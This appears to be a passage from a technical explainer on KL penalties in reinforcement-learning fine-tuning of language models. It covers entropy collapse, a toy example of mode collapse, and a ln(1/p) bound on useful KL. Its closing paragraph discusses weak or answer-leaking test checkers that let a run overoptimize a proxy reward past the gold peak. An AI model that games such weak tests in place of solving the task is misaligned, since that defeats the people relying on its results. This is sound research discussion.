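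Removing the penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of its outputs fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. A coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving. Here the penalty serves to preserve exploration early in training, rather than to stop the policy from moving past the point where gold reward peaks.

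A KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual KL penalty, like those trained with none, forgot earlier abilities and became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Dymetman's explanation starts from the tilted policy for a right-or-wrong reward, which approaches π₀ restricted to correct responses as λ approaches zero, and so keeps all their variety. A real network may be unable to represent that policy. A small λ then favours whichever policy it can represent that is correct most often, even if that policy gives the same answer every time.

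His toy example has 27 possible three-token sequences, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The model chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't learn to match the last token to the first. π₀ is correct 35% of the time, so restricting it to correct sequences would take only 1.05 nats. At λ = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at λ = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. If the 27 sequences were equally likely under π₀, always giving the same one would take 3.3 nats, over two nats more than is needed to always be correct.

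For a verifiable reward, useful KL is at most ln(1/p), which is a natural upper limit on how much to allow. If π₀ solves a third of the prompts 50% of the time, a third 10% of the time and a third 1% of the time, solving all of them every time takes an average of 2.5 nats per prompt. A run that reaches 20 nats on such prompts has used most of its KL on something other than correctness. That may be harmless, or the model may have lost variety or forgotten skills, and the reward would be the same in either case.

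If the checker is right, β is zero and there is no gold peak to avoid, so the reason to limit KL is no longer errors in the reward but the other drawbacks of moving away from π₀. But a checker can be wrong. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit the tasks they had generated, it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% as giving away the answer. They had a model repair these tasks and dropped the ones it couldn't fix. Without such repairs, the test score is a proxy reward like any other, and nothing stops a run with no KL penalty from passing the gold peak.
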